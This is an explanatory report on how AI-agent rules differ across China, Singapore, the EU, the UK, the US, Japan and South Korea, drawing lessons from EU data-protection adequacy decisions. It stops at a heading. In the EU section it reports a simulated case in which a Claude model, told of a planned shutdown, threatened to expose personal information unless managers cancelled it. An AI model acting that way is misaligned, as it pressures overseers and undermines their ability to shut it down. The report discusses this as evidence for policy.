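# Making different national rules on AI agents work together: lessons from data protection

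## What would it mean for national rules on AI agents to be interoperable?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot asked for running shoes writes a list, whereas an agent compares shops, fills in the delivery address and pays. Governments have begun to write rules for agents, and the rules differ between countries. But a single agent may be developed in one country, run by a company in a second and act on people in a third. A company that sells its agent in twenty countries could have to prove the same thing twenty times. A regulator in any one of them may find that the agent's developers and the records of what it did are all in other countries.

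One proposed solution is to make national rules interoperable, so that compliance with one country's rules counts, fully or partly, as compliance with another's, even though the rules differ. Countries have struggled with a similar problem in data protection law for decades, and their record is the best available evidence of what such arrangements can do for AI agents.

### Agents and the controls on them

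Lawyers have not settled what an agent is. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that EU law does not define the term, but argues that the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, are wide enough to cover agents. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, found that legal definitions regularly confuse what a model can do with how developers build an agent around it. The working definition above is close to the one in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). If two countries define "agent" differently, a certificate from one may not cover the system that the other wants to check.

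An agent's components are less controversial. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent as built around a language model, with instructions, a memory and a set of tools. The tools largely determine how much harm the agent can do. An agent that can only read a database is a modest risk, while one that controls a web browser can do nearly anything a person can do with a browser.

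A safety control is a measure that limits, records, tests or stops what an agent does. IMDA's guide suggests giving the agent only the tools its task needs, giving it an identity that can be traced to a responsible person or department, and logging its tool calls. It also suggests testing before release whether the agent follows company policy, and having a procedure for taking it offline. Under the guide's suggestions, a human would approve irreversible steps such as payments, and users could set the amount above which the agent must ask before spending.

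Why anyone would want such a threshold is clear from an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount. The AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine, and at the Wall Street Journal's offices the system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An approval step for anything above fifty dollars would probably have caught the console, provided that the person approving was still reading the requests. (IMDA warns that people stop doing so when the requests are frequent and the system has behaved well so far.)

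Agents cross borders more easily than physical products do. An imported toaster passes through customs, has an importer who answers for it, and can be taken off the shelf by an inspector, whereas an agent needs only a network connection. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published by Just Security and written by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, points out that because many agents act online, their harms cross borders as readily as their actions do; an agent that writes and runs code can introduce a security hole into software that people use on another continent. The provider can also change an agent's model or instructions overnight without anything new passing through customs.

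The home country is where an agent's provider has its seat, and the host country is where the agent's actions take effect. A host country's laws can cover foreign providers. The AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, applies to providers who place systems on the EU market wherever they have their seat, and also to systems whose output people use inside the EU. But even with jurisdiction over a foreign company, a regulator needs evidence to know what the company's agent has been doing, and most of that evidence is abroad.

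### Same rules, linked rules, linked software

Harmonisation means making the rules the same. The EU did this for personal data with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so that data can move from Lisbon to Helsinki under one law. Interoperability means making different rules work together while leaving the differences in place. Robinson, Kizawa and Ronchi (2021), in *Interoperability of privacy and data protection frameworks*, report that experts at a 2018 roundtable broadly agreed that "interoperable" need not mean identical, or even harmonised.

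Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, treat harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept, that of simplifying a crowded field of rules, and define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between those rules. That may be good enough for a company's compliance department, since its costs fall either way. For a government the difference is large, because harmonisation requires a parliament to change its law, whereas interoperability requires recognition, which is a decision by one authority to rely on another country's law, certificate or test result.

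Technical interoperability, the ability of software to exchange messages, is different from interoperability between national rules. Agents already have common protocols for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol connects them to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects them to one another. Two agents can negotiate a purchase over Agent2Agent without any technical error while their operators face conflicting laws. Suppose that two countries' laws both apply to the buying agent. One requires the agent's provider to keep a full record of the purchase for two years, and the other requires the provider to delete the buyer's details once the parcel arrives. The provider cannot comply with both laws, even if the protocol works perfectly.

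*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for verifying agents' identities in China. It concludes that these identities would not automatically be valid under the EU's framework for electronic identity, just as a Chinese national ID card is not valid as a travel document. Acceptance abroad would require mutual recognition agreements or a mechanism that doesn't depend on any single jurisdiction. Neither exists for agent identities, and a better file format would not remove the need for one. The paper also predicts that countries with a strong rule of law will have to refuse requests to trace an agent's owner when the requesting country lacks equivalent due process, and that agent commerce will split between countries with such protections and those without. This is only a forecast, but it correctly identifies why recognition is hard, since an authority that accepts a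 foreign credential is also trusting the institutions behind it.

### Why privacy law is the precedent

Data protection laws restrict transfers abroad, because otherwise a company could escape them by moving its files. The problem was already visible in the 1970s. By 1980 about half the members of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had privacy laws or were about to pass them, and governments worried that the differences would disrupt banking and insurance. Their answer was the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980), a non-binding text with eight principles:

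- limits on collection
- data quality
- a stated purpose
- limits on use
- security
- openness
- the individual's right to see and correct data
- accountability of whoever controls the data

Members were to let data flow to one another, but a country could still block a transfer if the recipient country did not yet substantially observe the Guidelines, or if re-export of the data would circumvent its own law. The accompanying memorandum also noted a common interest in preventing the creation of places where companies could easily get round national rules. Choosing where to locate or launch to face weaker rules is now called regulatory arbitrage.

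According to Robinson and colleagues, 128 of 194 countries had data protection or privacy legislation by April 2020, and the principles in those laws largely reflect the OECD's. But the Guidelines set only minimum standards, which countries could add to, and the OECD (2013) kept that clause when it revised the text. National laws and institutions then diverged. Some laws in Asia start from the individual's consent to a transfer, others from a judgement about the destination country, and some countries have no independent privacy regulator. When the OECD asked governments in 2019 what hindered data flows, the 31 respondents most often named uncertainty about the legal regimes, followed by incompatibility between them. Nearly forty years of agreement on principles had not removed the need for some further arrangement, which suggests that shared AI principles may not be enough on their own.

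The parallel with data transfer rules is imperfect. A privacy regulator enforces those rules against a company on its own territory that wants to send data abroad. Rules on agents mostly apply when a foreign provider's system enters the host country, and the company that has to comply may have no office there.

### A law, a company or a product

A good deal of confusion about recognition comes from not stating what is being recognised. The Partnership on AI, for example, wants governments to recognise one another's certification, audit requirements and evaluation regimes, and lists cross-border agents among the problems to work on. This could mean quite different things depending on whether an authority is trusting a country, a company or a product.

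An authority can recognise a foreign country's law after examining its legal system as a whole, including the regulators and the courts. It then does not assess individual companies. In the EU's adequacy decisions, for example, the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. A dental practice in Hamburg can then use an appointment booking service in that country and send it patients' names much as it would send them to a service in Munich.

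A country can instead recognise a company's practices. An assessor checks the company's policies and complaint handling against a common list, and the resulting certificate covers only that company. The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), a certification scheme that began among Asia-Pacific economies, work this way. An online shop in a country that accepts such certificates can pass its customers' addresses to a certified delivery company abroad, even if the delivery company's country has no general privacy law.

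A country can also recognise a test result or certificate for a product from another country. For example, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a model of electric kettle, and the importing country allows its sale without testing it again. Conformity assessment is any check that a product, system or organisation meets a stated requirement, and governments make mutual recognition agreements to accept each other's results.

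What can go wrong after an assessment depends on whether it examined a country's law, a company or a product. A company may break a good law, and a well-run company can still release a bad agent. Product tests examine the agent itself, but they may be less reliable for agents than for kettles, because a kettle in a shop is the same as the one tested in the laboratory, while an agent may have changed since it was tested. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when the model is combined with particular tools in a particular setting. If they are right, regulators who test only the model will learn rather little about the agent a customer uses.

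Trade negotiators have sometimes ignored the distinction. Bacchus, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Interoperability of Data Governance Regimes*, observe that for the EU, interoperability means that the other country's legal system offers essentially equivalent protection, while some Asia-Pacific countries will share personal data based on voluntary certificates and company commitments. The main trans-Pacific trade agreement, the CPTPP, lets members meet its privacy obligation with either a comprehensive law or a law that enforces companies' voluntary promises. It is disputed whether these two kinds of law give people equivalent protection, since one company's promise does not give a person a regulator to complain to about another company.

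### A purchasing agent in three countries

Suppose a US company makes a model, and a firm in Singapore uses it to build a purchasing agent. The firm adds tools for searching shops and making payments, and sells the agent by subscription. A shopper in Germany tells the agent to find and buy a pram for under €400. Singapore is the home country and Germany is the host country. The United States is neither, although much of what the agent can do comes from the US model.

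The example goes slightly beyond what is currently on the market. The Star's *Agentic commerce* (2026) reported in May that the first pilots of fully autonomous shopping, including payment, were limited to the United States. According to the article, the practice was probably already lawful in many other countries, but questions remained about liability, contracts, consumer protection and payments.

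*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists the places whose law could govern what an AI system does: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects live. For the pram purchase, these are Germany, Singapore and the United States, plus a fourth country if the servers are in, say, Ireland.

The list of authorities that might claim a say is longer. In the EU, it includes the Commission's AI Office, which began enforcing the AI Act alongside national authorities on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Germany has its own market surveillance authorities, which check products and AI systems on sale there, and data protection authorities, which may take an interest because the agent handles the shopper's name and address. Inside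 Global Tech notes that data protection authorities in France, Spain and the United Kingdom have already published views on agents. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, might ask about the payment. In Singapore, the obvious candidates are IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission. In the United States, they are the state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

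Suppose the Singapore firm has built in a spending limit, so the agent must ask the shopper before it pays more than €200, and a laboratory in Singapore has tested the limit and found that it works. A German authority could demand a fresh assessment, or it could accept the laboratory's report and check only what the laboratory left out. If it accepts the report, the spending limit becomes a portable control, which is a safety control whose evidence a second country accepts without repeating the whole assessment.

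## How do national rules on AI agents differ today?

As of December 2026, the EU's AI rules do not require the spending limit described in the Singapore laboratory's report, and Singapore's AI rules do not require anyone to build or test one. A German authority would want to know both facts before relying on the report. China and Singapore have published government guidance on agents in general, but neither document is a law. The EU has a binding AI law that covers agents without naming them, but it has postponed the duties that matter most for agents until December 2027 or later. British regulators apply data protection, consumer and financial law to agents. In the United States, the binding AI laws closest to rules on agents are state laws on the largest model developers.

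### China

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* together with the state planning agency and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full English translation. Half of the policy document's 38 numbered items describe uses the government wants to encourage, from organising court files to dispatching electricity.

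The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the same five abilities. This wide definition mentions neither software tools nor limited human direction, and the list of uses includes robots that clean, carry goods and help to look after old people. A cleaning robot could therefore count as an agent in China but not in a country whose definition requires a language model.

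Item 6 sorts an agent's decisions into three classes: those only the user may take, those the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those it may take alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides by itself and to overrule it, and the agent must stay within what they have authorised. In the pram purchase, the agent could presumably compare shops alone but would need authorisation to pay. But the Opinions do not assign any particular decision to a class, so they do not settle whether an agent may place orders, delete files or approve loans, as Geopolitechs asks.

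Item 11 divides agents by where they work and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses are allowed and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on reporting, companies' own compliance assessments, and rules set by platforms and industry bodies. Item 12 adds third-party testing services and briefly mentions mutual recognition of their results. The authorities are also to explore registration platforms that would hold an agent's digital identity and information about its developer and certificates, as well as blockchain and similar methods for tracing what agents do in important settings.

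Commentators disagree about whether the Opinions bind companies. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao lists them among three regulatory developments of July 2026 and sees a move towards "more detailed, operational and risk-based rules". Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing and recalls. By contrast, Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) treats the Opinions as a high-level document that prepares for regulation. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, regards them as a supporting document for "AI+", the government's programme to spread AI through the economy, and expects legislation later.

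The text supports Wang and Trivium's reading. It sets no penalties or date of entry into force, and most of its sentences instruct officials to study, explore, encourage or improve something. Under item 11, regulators impose filing and testing "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a company's duty to file would have to come from one of those. Item 5 calls for faster research into regulations on agents, which suggests that the Opinions do not themselves contain such regulations. The Opinions are therefore policy guidance, but Wang argues that they give public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platforms rules for pilots and roll-out. A state hospital choosing an agent may well treat them as instructions.

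Part of the confusion probably comes from a different text, the binding *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. They do not cover work assistants or customer service bots. The provider of an AI companion must assess its safety and report to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The provider may not offer virtual partners to minors. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to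 $30,000), and the authorities can order a provider to stop the service.

Shortly before that date, two popular apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, announced that they would switch off their "agents", as China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) recounts. These were customised agents, including humanlike ones that users had set up themselves. Anyone who saw only the announcements could easily conclude that China's agent rules had come into force. The pram agent has nothing to fear from the Measures so long as it does not try to befriend the shopper. (Latham & Watkins also think it unlikely that the Measures reach providers outside China, in contrast to China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, which expressly does.)

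On 6 November 2026, China's industry ministry issued a binding notice on agents that carry out tasks, but it covers only phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent already installed. The notice is the first to bring such devices under the licensing system for telecommunications equipment, according to 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026). Phones already need a network-access permit, so the ministry can enforce the notice by withholding one.

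*工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a newspaper summary, lists the main requirements. During network-access testing, the manufacturer must verify that the agent and device work together, and must also have the risk of fraud assessed. Agents on the device should carry a unique identity code that follows national standards. The device must stay the same after it gets its permit, and the manufacturer must report any major change to the ministry and submit the device for retesting. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) adds that before sending an upgrade to devices already in use, the manufacturer needs an upgrade plan that experts have assessed.

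These provisions directly address agents that change after a test, but only if the agent comes with the hardware. They don't cover an agent that runs in a web browser, because it has no network-access permit that could be withdrawn.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments, which item 13 of the Opinions encourages. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on personal information and agents (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). On 4 November, a research institute under the industry ministry launched a broader convention with companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Its eight measures include security defences and user protection (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact to Govern*, 2026, lists all eight). The CAC's general AI safety framework now also covers agents.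 It reached its third version in September, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026).

### Singapore

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* makes many of the same recommendations as the Chinese Opinions, but its legal status is far easier to establish. The framework is voluntary, and the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or buy them from others. Its four dimensions are limiting risks beforehand, making people accountable for the agent, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and helping end users act responsibly through transparency and training.

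The Singapore firm's spending limit puts the first two of these into practice, since it restricts what the agent can do and sets when it must ask. Leaving out the limit would have broken no rule in the framework, but the firm would still have to obey Singapore's data protection law if the agent leaked shoppers' addresses.

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation lists the update as an adopted "design requirement" in its entry *Infocomm Media Development Authority issued Updated Model AI Governance Framework*. Anyone comparing countries by these labels would mistake Singapore's guidance for a product rule.

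When the framework came out in January, IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agent applications. Without an official method, a Singaporean laboratory has to agree with its customer on what counts as passing. The German authority would then have to judge the method as well as the result, which would make accepting the report less convenient.

### The European Union

The AI Act applies both to an agent as a complete system and to the model inside it, with different duties for each.

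Most of the Act's duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides whether someone gets a loan. An agent for sorting job applications is therefore high-risk, but the pram agent probably is not, because shopping is not on the list.

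General assistants are harder to classify, because the same agent may sort CVs and buy a pram. If a provider could avoid the Act's main duties by declaring that its agent was not for recruitment, those duties would not apply to many of the most capable agents. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission therefore proposed to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits their purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of that material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

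Providers of high-risk systems must have the system's conformity assessed before sale, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. These duties do not apply yet, because in June 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products.

The duties already in force are narrower. Eight prohibitions, including those on social scoring and harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026. Mills dates the transparency duties to 2 August 2026. These generally require the provider of an agent that deals directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI system.

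Developers of general-purpose models also have duties now, with extra ones for the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to fulfil those duties, and a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. The code covers agents more directly than the Act does. It requires developers to test how a model behaves when it has tools and pursues a goal over many steps, and to examine at least four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model's release. In the pram example, these duties would fall on the US company that made the model, provided that the model is capable enough, and not on the Singapore firm that gave it access to payments.

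Gardhouse and colleagues find gaps in the Act's treatment of agents in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Their most concrete argument is about performance. The Act requires accuracy, which assumes that someone can say what a correct output is. That is possible for a system that recognises images, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. An agent can also be competent and still choose unacceptable means. In a simulated company, Anthropic's model Claude learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. It disregarded limits on how to pursue a goal, a failure that an accuracy score would do little to detect.

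They find that the Act itself contains little about malicious use of agents, while the code of practice requires extensive precautions. Their privacy concern is that an agent carries information from one part of a person's life into another, for instance from private messages into a work task. They also argue that the oversight provisions are poorly suited to systems meant to work without a human.

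They also note that industry has a large part in writing the standards, that national authorities and the Commission's AI Office divide enforcement between them, and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. The division of responsibility between companies also causes problems. The Omnibus partly addressed this by requiring the original provider to supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing when another firm adapts its system for a high-risk purpose. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system in this way, and many providers will presumably specify this.

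This criticism is of the law as written. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no regulator has enforced them against an agent, and standards or guidelines could still close some of the gaps before December 2027.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In March 2026 the regulators for competition, financial conduct, personal data and communications published a joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Digital Watch's summary, also titled *The future of agentic AI*, stresses that the paper is a contribution to debate and not regulatory policy. But the four regulators agree that the binding laws it discusses already apply to agents, and a company cannot defend itself by blaming its agent.

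The DRCF defines agentic AI as systems of agents that behave and interact autonomously to achieve their objectives, and places agents on a scale of five levels. The lowest level, a "tool", only reacts. An "assistant" plans a few steps and leaves the user to carry them out. An "operator" completes a bounded task once someone has authorised it, and the pram agent would be one. Most products are assistants or operators, and the two highest levels, "collaborator" and "autonomous actor", are still largely theoretical.

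The law that applies depends on what the agent does. The DRCF gives the example of a retailer's customer assistant, which could concern the data protection regulator when it decides on credit, the financial regulator when it arranges a loan, and the competition authority when it steers customers away from rivals. According to *DRCF*, a commentary on the paper by the law firm Ashurst, an agent that gathers information from several websites and presents it to the user might also count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content, such as fraud. This duty could apply to the Singapore firm if it sold its agent in Britain.

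British law has also moved away from EU law on automated decisions. Until February 2026, the UK version of the GDPR largely prohibited decisions with legal or similarly serious effects made without human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with one that permits more such decisions, subject to safeguards. Where data protection law requires human involvement, the person involved must have real power to intervene. The data protection regulator is to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will count as evidence in enforcement and will probably address agents directly.

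Digital Watch contrasts the EU's attempt to prevent some harms before a system reaches the market with Britain's reliance on enforcement afterwards. It adds that enforcement after the event may be too slow for the scenario the DRCF considers the most acute near-term risk, in which mediocre agents are in use everywhere and harm many consumers at once. A regulator that acts afterwards also depends on records. The DRCF treats logs of an agent's actions as a foundation of good governance, but no general British rule requires every agent to keep them.

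### The United States

Congress has passed no statute on AI agents. NIST, the federal standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that includes work on agents' security and identity, but companies don't have to follow NIST's standards unless another law or a contract requires it. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Under it, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors would examine how a large developer runs its business and would probably not check how much a customer's purchasing agent is allowed to spend.

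In the United States, the binding AI laws most relevant to agents are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three concern developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In California and New York, the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California can accept some federal reporting standards in place of its own. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, making it the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

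These laws apply to companies based on the scale of their models and business, regardless of what any particular agent does. The US company that made the pram agent's model may well have duties under them, but the Singapore firm almost certainly has none, even though it decided which tools the agent could use.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets out principles, government tasks and an expectation that companies will cooperate, but no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and lending, and some large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.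 Neither law was written for agents, so in South Korea, as in the EU, a provider's duties depend largely on the field in which its agent works.

### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Definition of an agent | Human approval | Identity | Logging | Checks before release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution | Three classes of decision; the user has the last word | Registration platforms under study; unique code for agents on devices | Tracing to be explored in important settings | Filing and testing planned for sensitive sectors; network-access test for devices with agents | Opinions: policy guidance. Device notice and companion Measures: binding |
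| Singapore | A language model with instructions, memory and tools | At significant checkpoints | Traceable to a responsible person or department | Tool calls | Baseline tests advised | Voluntary |
| EU | None; agents count as AI systems | Human oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No agent identity; people must know they face an AI system | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Binding, with the main duties postponed |
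| United Kingdom | Systems of agents that act autonomously towards objectives (joint paper) | Safeguards for significant automated decisions | "Know your agent" checks under discussion | No general rule; regulators regard logs as essential | No general rule | Existing laws: binding. Joint paper: not policy |
| United States | None in federal statute | No federal agent rule | NIST is working on standards | No federal agent rule | Large frontier developers publish safety frameworks under state law | State laws: binding. Accord and NIST standards: voluntary |
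| Japan | None in the AI Promotion Act | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Statute without fines |
| South Korea | None; agents count as AI systems | Human oversight of high-impact AI | No specific rule | Records of safety measures for high-impact AI | Provider checks whether its system is high-impact | Binding, with a grace period for fines |

Most of the differences in the table are in wording or strictness, and a company can deal with them by building to the strictest version. For example, a payment above the €200 threshold is, in Chinese terms, a decision that needs the user's authorisation. In Singapore's framework the same threshold is a checkpoint, and under the AI Act it could form part of the human oversight of a high-risk agent. One confirmation screen could serve for all three, though the company might still have to prove to each authority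 separately that the screen works.

Differences in strictness do not put national rules in conflict. British law permits some automated decisions that EU law restricts, but it does not require anyone to make them. A lender can therefore comply with both by putting a human in charge of every refusal. This slows its decisions in Britain, where the law would have allowed it to refuse applicants without a human.

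Other rules look like opposites but rarely apply to the same service. China's companion Measures require a provider to notice when a user is in extreme distress and to respond, while the AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. But the Chinese Measures exclude work assistants and educational services, and they apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider can comply with both laws by running one version in China and another in Europe, though this is expensive.

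Two laws truly conflict when both apply to the same act and one requires what the other forbids. The clearest example is access to logs. Suppose an authority outside the EU orders the Singapore firm to hand over the record of the German shopper's purchase, and the order is enforceable in Singapore. The GDPR also applies, because the firm serves shoppers in Germany, and it does not recognise such an order on its own unless an international agreement supports it. Unless the firm finds another legal ground for the transfer, it must disobey either the order or the GDPR, however the agent is designed.

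The rules on updates could conflict over timing. A Chinese manufacturer has to obtain an expert assessment before it upgrades the agent on phones already in use. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a provider that learns that its system does not comply will have to correct it immediately. If the manufacturer maintains a single worldwide version, it may be unable to correct the agent immediately and also wait for the assessment. It could avoid the problem by maintaining a separate version for China, but it would then have two agents to test. No such case has come to light, and how often one would arise depends on how long the Chinese assessments take.

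Identity codes do not yet cause a conflict between EU and Chinese rules. EU law does not forbid agents to carry them, and the registration platforms in the Chinese Opinions are still only a proposal. But a code that can be traced to a particular shopper in Germany is personal data. If China required registration for dealing with agents on its networks, a provider would need a basis under the GDPR to transfer that shopper's details to a Chinese register. The EU has not issued an adequacy decision for China, so the provider would have to find another basis.

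## How do EU adequacy decisions work, and why have they been struck down?

An adequacy decision can allow data transfers to a whole country, so if China had one, that provider would not need another basis. The European Commission's decisions now cover sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation. The United States is on its third decision because the EU's Court of Justice annulled the first in 2015 and the second in 2020. Both times, the judges objected mainly to what American intelligence agencies could do with Europeans' data, rather than to how American companies handled it.

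### From first talks to repeal

The procedure is in Article 45 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Commission may find that a country, a territory, a sector within a country or an international organisation "ensures an adequate level of protection". Organisations in the EU can then send personal data there without a specific authorisation. The rest of the GDPR still applies to them, so if a shop had no right to collect its customers' birthdays, storing them in Uruguay, which has an adequacy decision, does not make the collection lawful.

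Before deciding, the Commission has to examine:

- the country's legal order, including the rule of law, human rights, national security law, public authorities' access to data, rules on sending data onward to further countries, and people's ability to enforce their rights in court
- its supervisory authorities, of which at least one must be independent, work effectively and have adequate powers of enforcement
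- its international commitments, particularly on data protection

A country with an exemplary privacy act can therefore fail because of its surveillance laws, or because foreigners cannot enforce the act.

The Commission first holds talks with the foreign government. In *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?*, a comparison of the Commission's adequacy decisions, Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025) cite the legal scholar Christopher Kuner's observation that these talks lead the country to commit informally to bringing its standards into line with the EU's. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page describes the formal procedure. The Commission proposes a decision, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national data protection authorities, gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states then approve the text, and the Commission adopts it.

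The EDPB's opinion does not bind the Commission. The member states' committee can block a decision but has never done so, according to Lynskey and colleagues. The European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to amend or withdraw a decision, but only on the ground that the Commission has exceeded its powers.

Brazil went through these steps quickly, in less than five months if the earlier talks are not counted. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection*, the procedure started on 5 September 2025, the EDPB gave its opinion on 4 November, and the Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. The decision took effect two days later. Brazil adopted a matching decision for data going from Brazil to the EU (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*).

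After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If the country no longer protects data adequately, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and consult the country on how to fix the problem. In urgent cases, it can act with immediate effect. A repeal does not apply retroactively, and companies may keep sending data to the country under other safeguards.

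Reviews have been slower than the four-year rule suggests. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, but the Commission did not publish its first review of the eleven decisions inherited from the 1995 Data Protection Directive until January 2024. It recognised South Korea in December 2021, and the EDPB adopted its statement on the first review of that decision on 11 November 2026, almost five years later.

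### Who is covered, and how far

When the Commission recognised Brazil in January 2026, it already had sixteen adequacy decisions in place, according to *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* (Duball). *The EU and Brazil agree to create the biggest area* (European Interest) lists eight in Europe: Switzerland, Andorra, the United Kingdom, Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, the Faroe Islands and the European Patent Organisation. Four are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Argentina and Uruguay), and the rest are Israel, South Korea, Japan and New Zealand. The European Patent Organisation was added in July 2025 and was the first international organisation on the list, according to *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos* (McGrath and Campinos, 2025).

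Kenya may be the next country to receive an adequacy decision. In November 2026, McGrath and Kassait announced progress towards a mutual arrangement, which would be the first between the EU and an African country (*Joint press statement by Michael McGrath*, 2026). Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides have concluded their negotiations. The Commission has not yet adopted a decision.

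Adequacy can be partial. Canada's decision covers only commercial organisations, so a hotel in Montreal can rely on it to receive a guest's details from Paris, but a Canadian ministry cannot. The decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined a particular programme. Most of the decisions also leave out data exchanged between police forces, with the exception of the United Kingdom, which has a second decision for law enforcement.

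An adequacy decision can also have an end date. Ordinarily, a decision stays in force until the Commission repeals it or the Court of Justice annuls it. But when the Commission recognised the United Kingdom in 2021, after Brexit, it set a time limit. The decision would have lapsed without a renewal, even if nobody had found anything wrong with British law. The United Kingdom was still on the list of recognised countries in January 2026.

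### Safe Harbour and the first Schrems ruling

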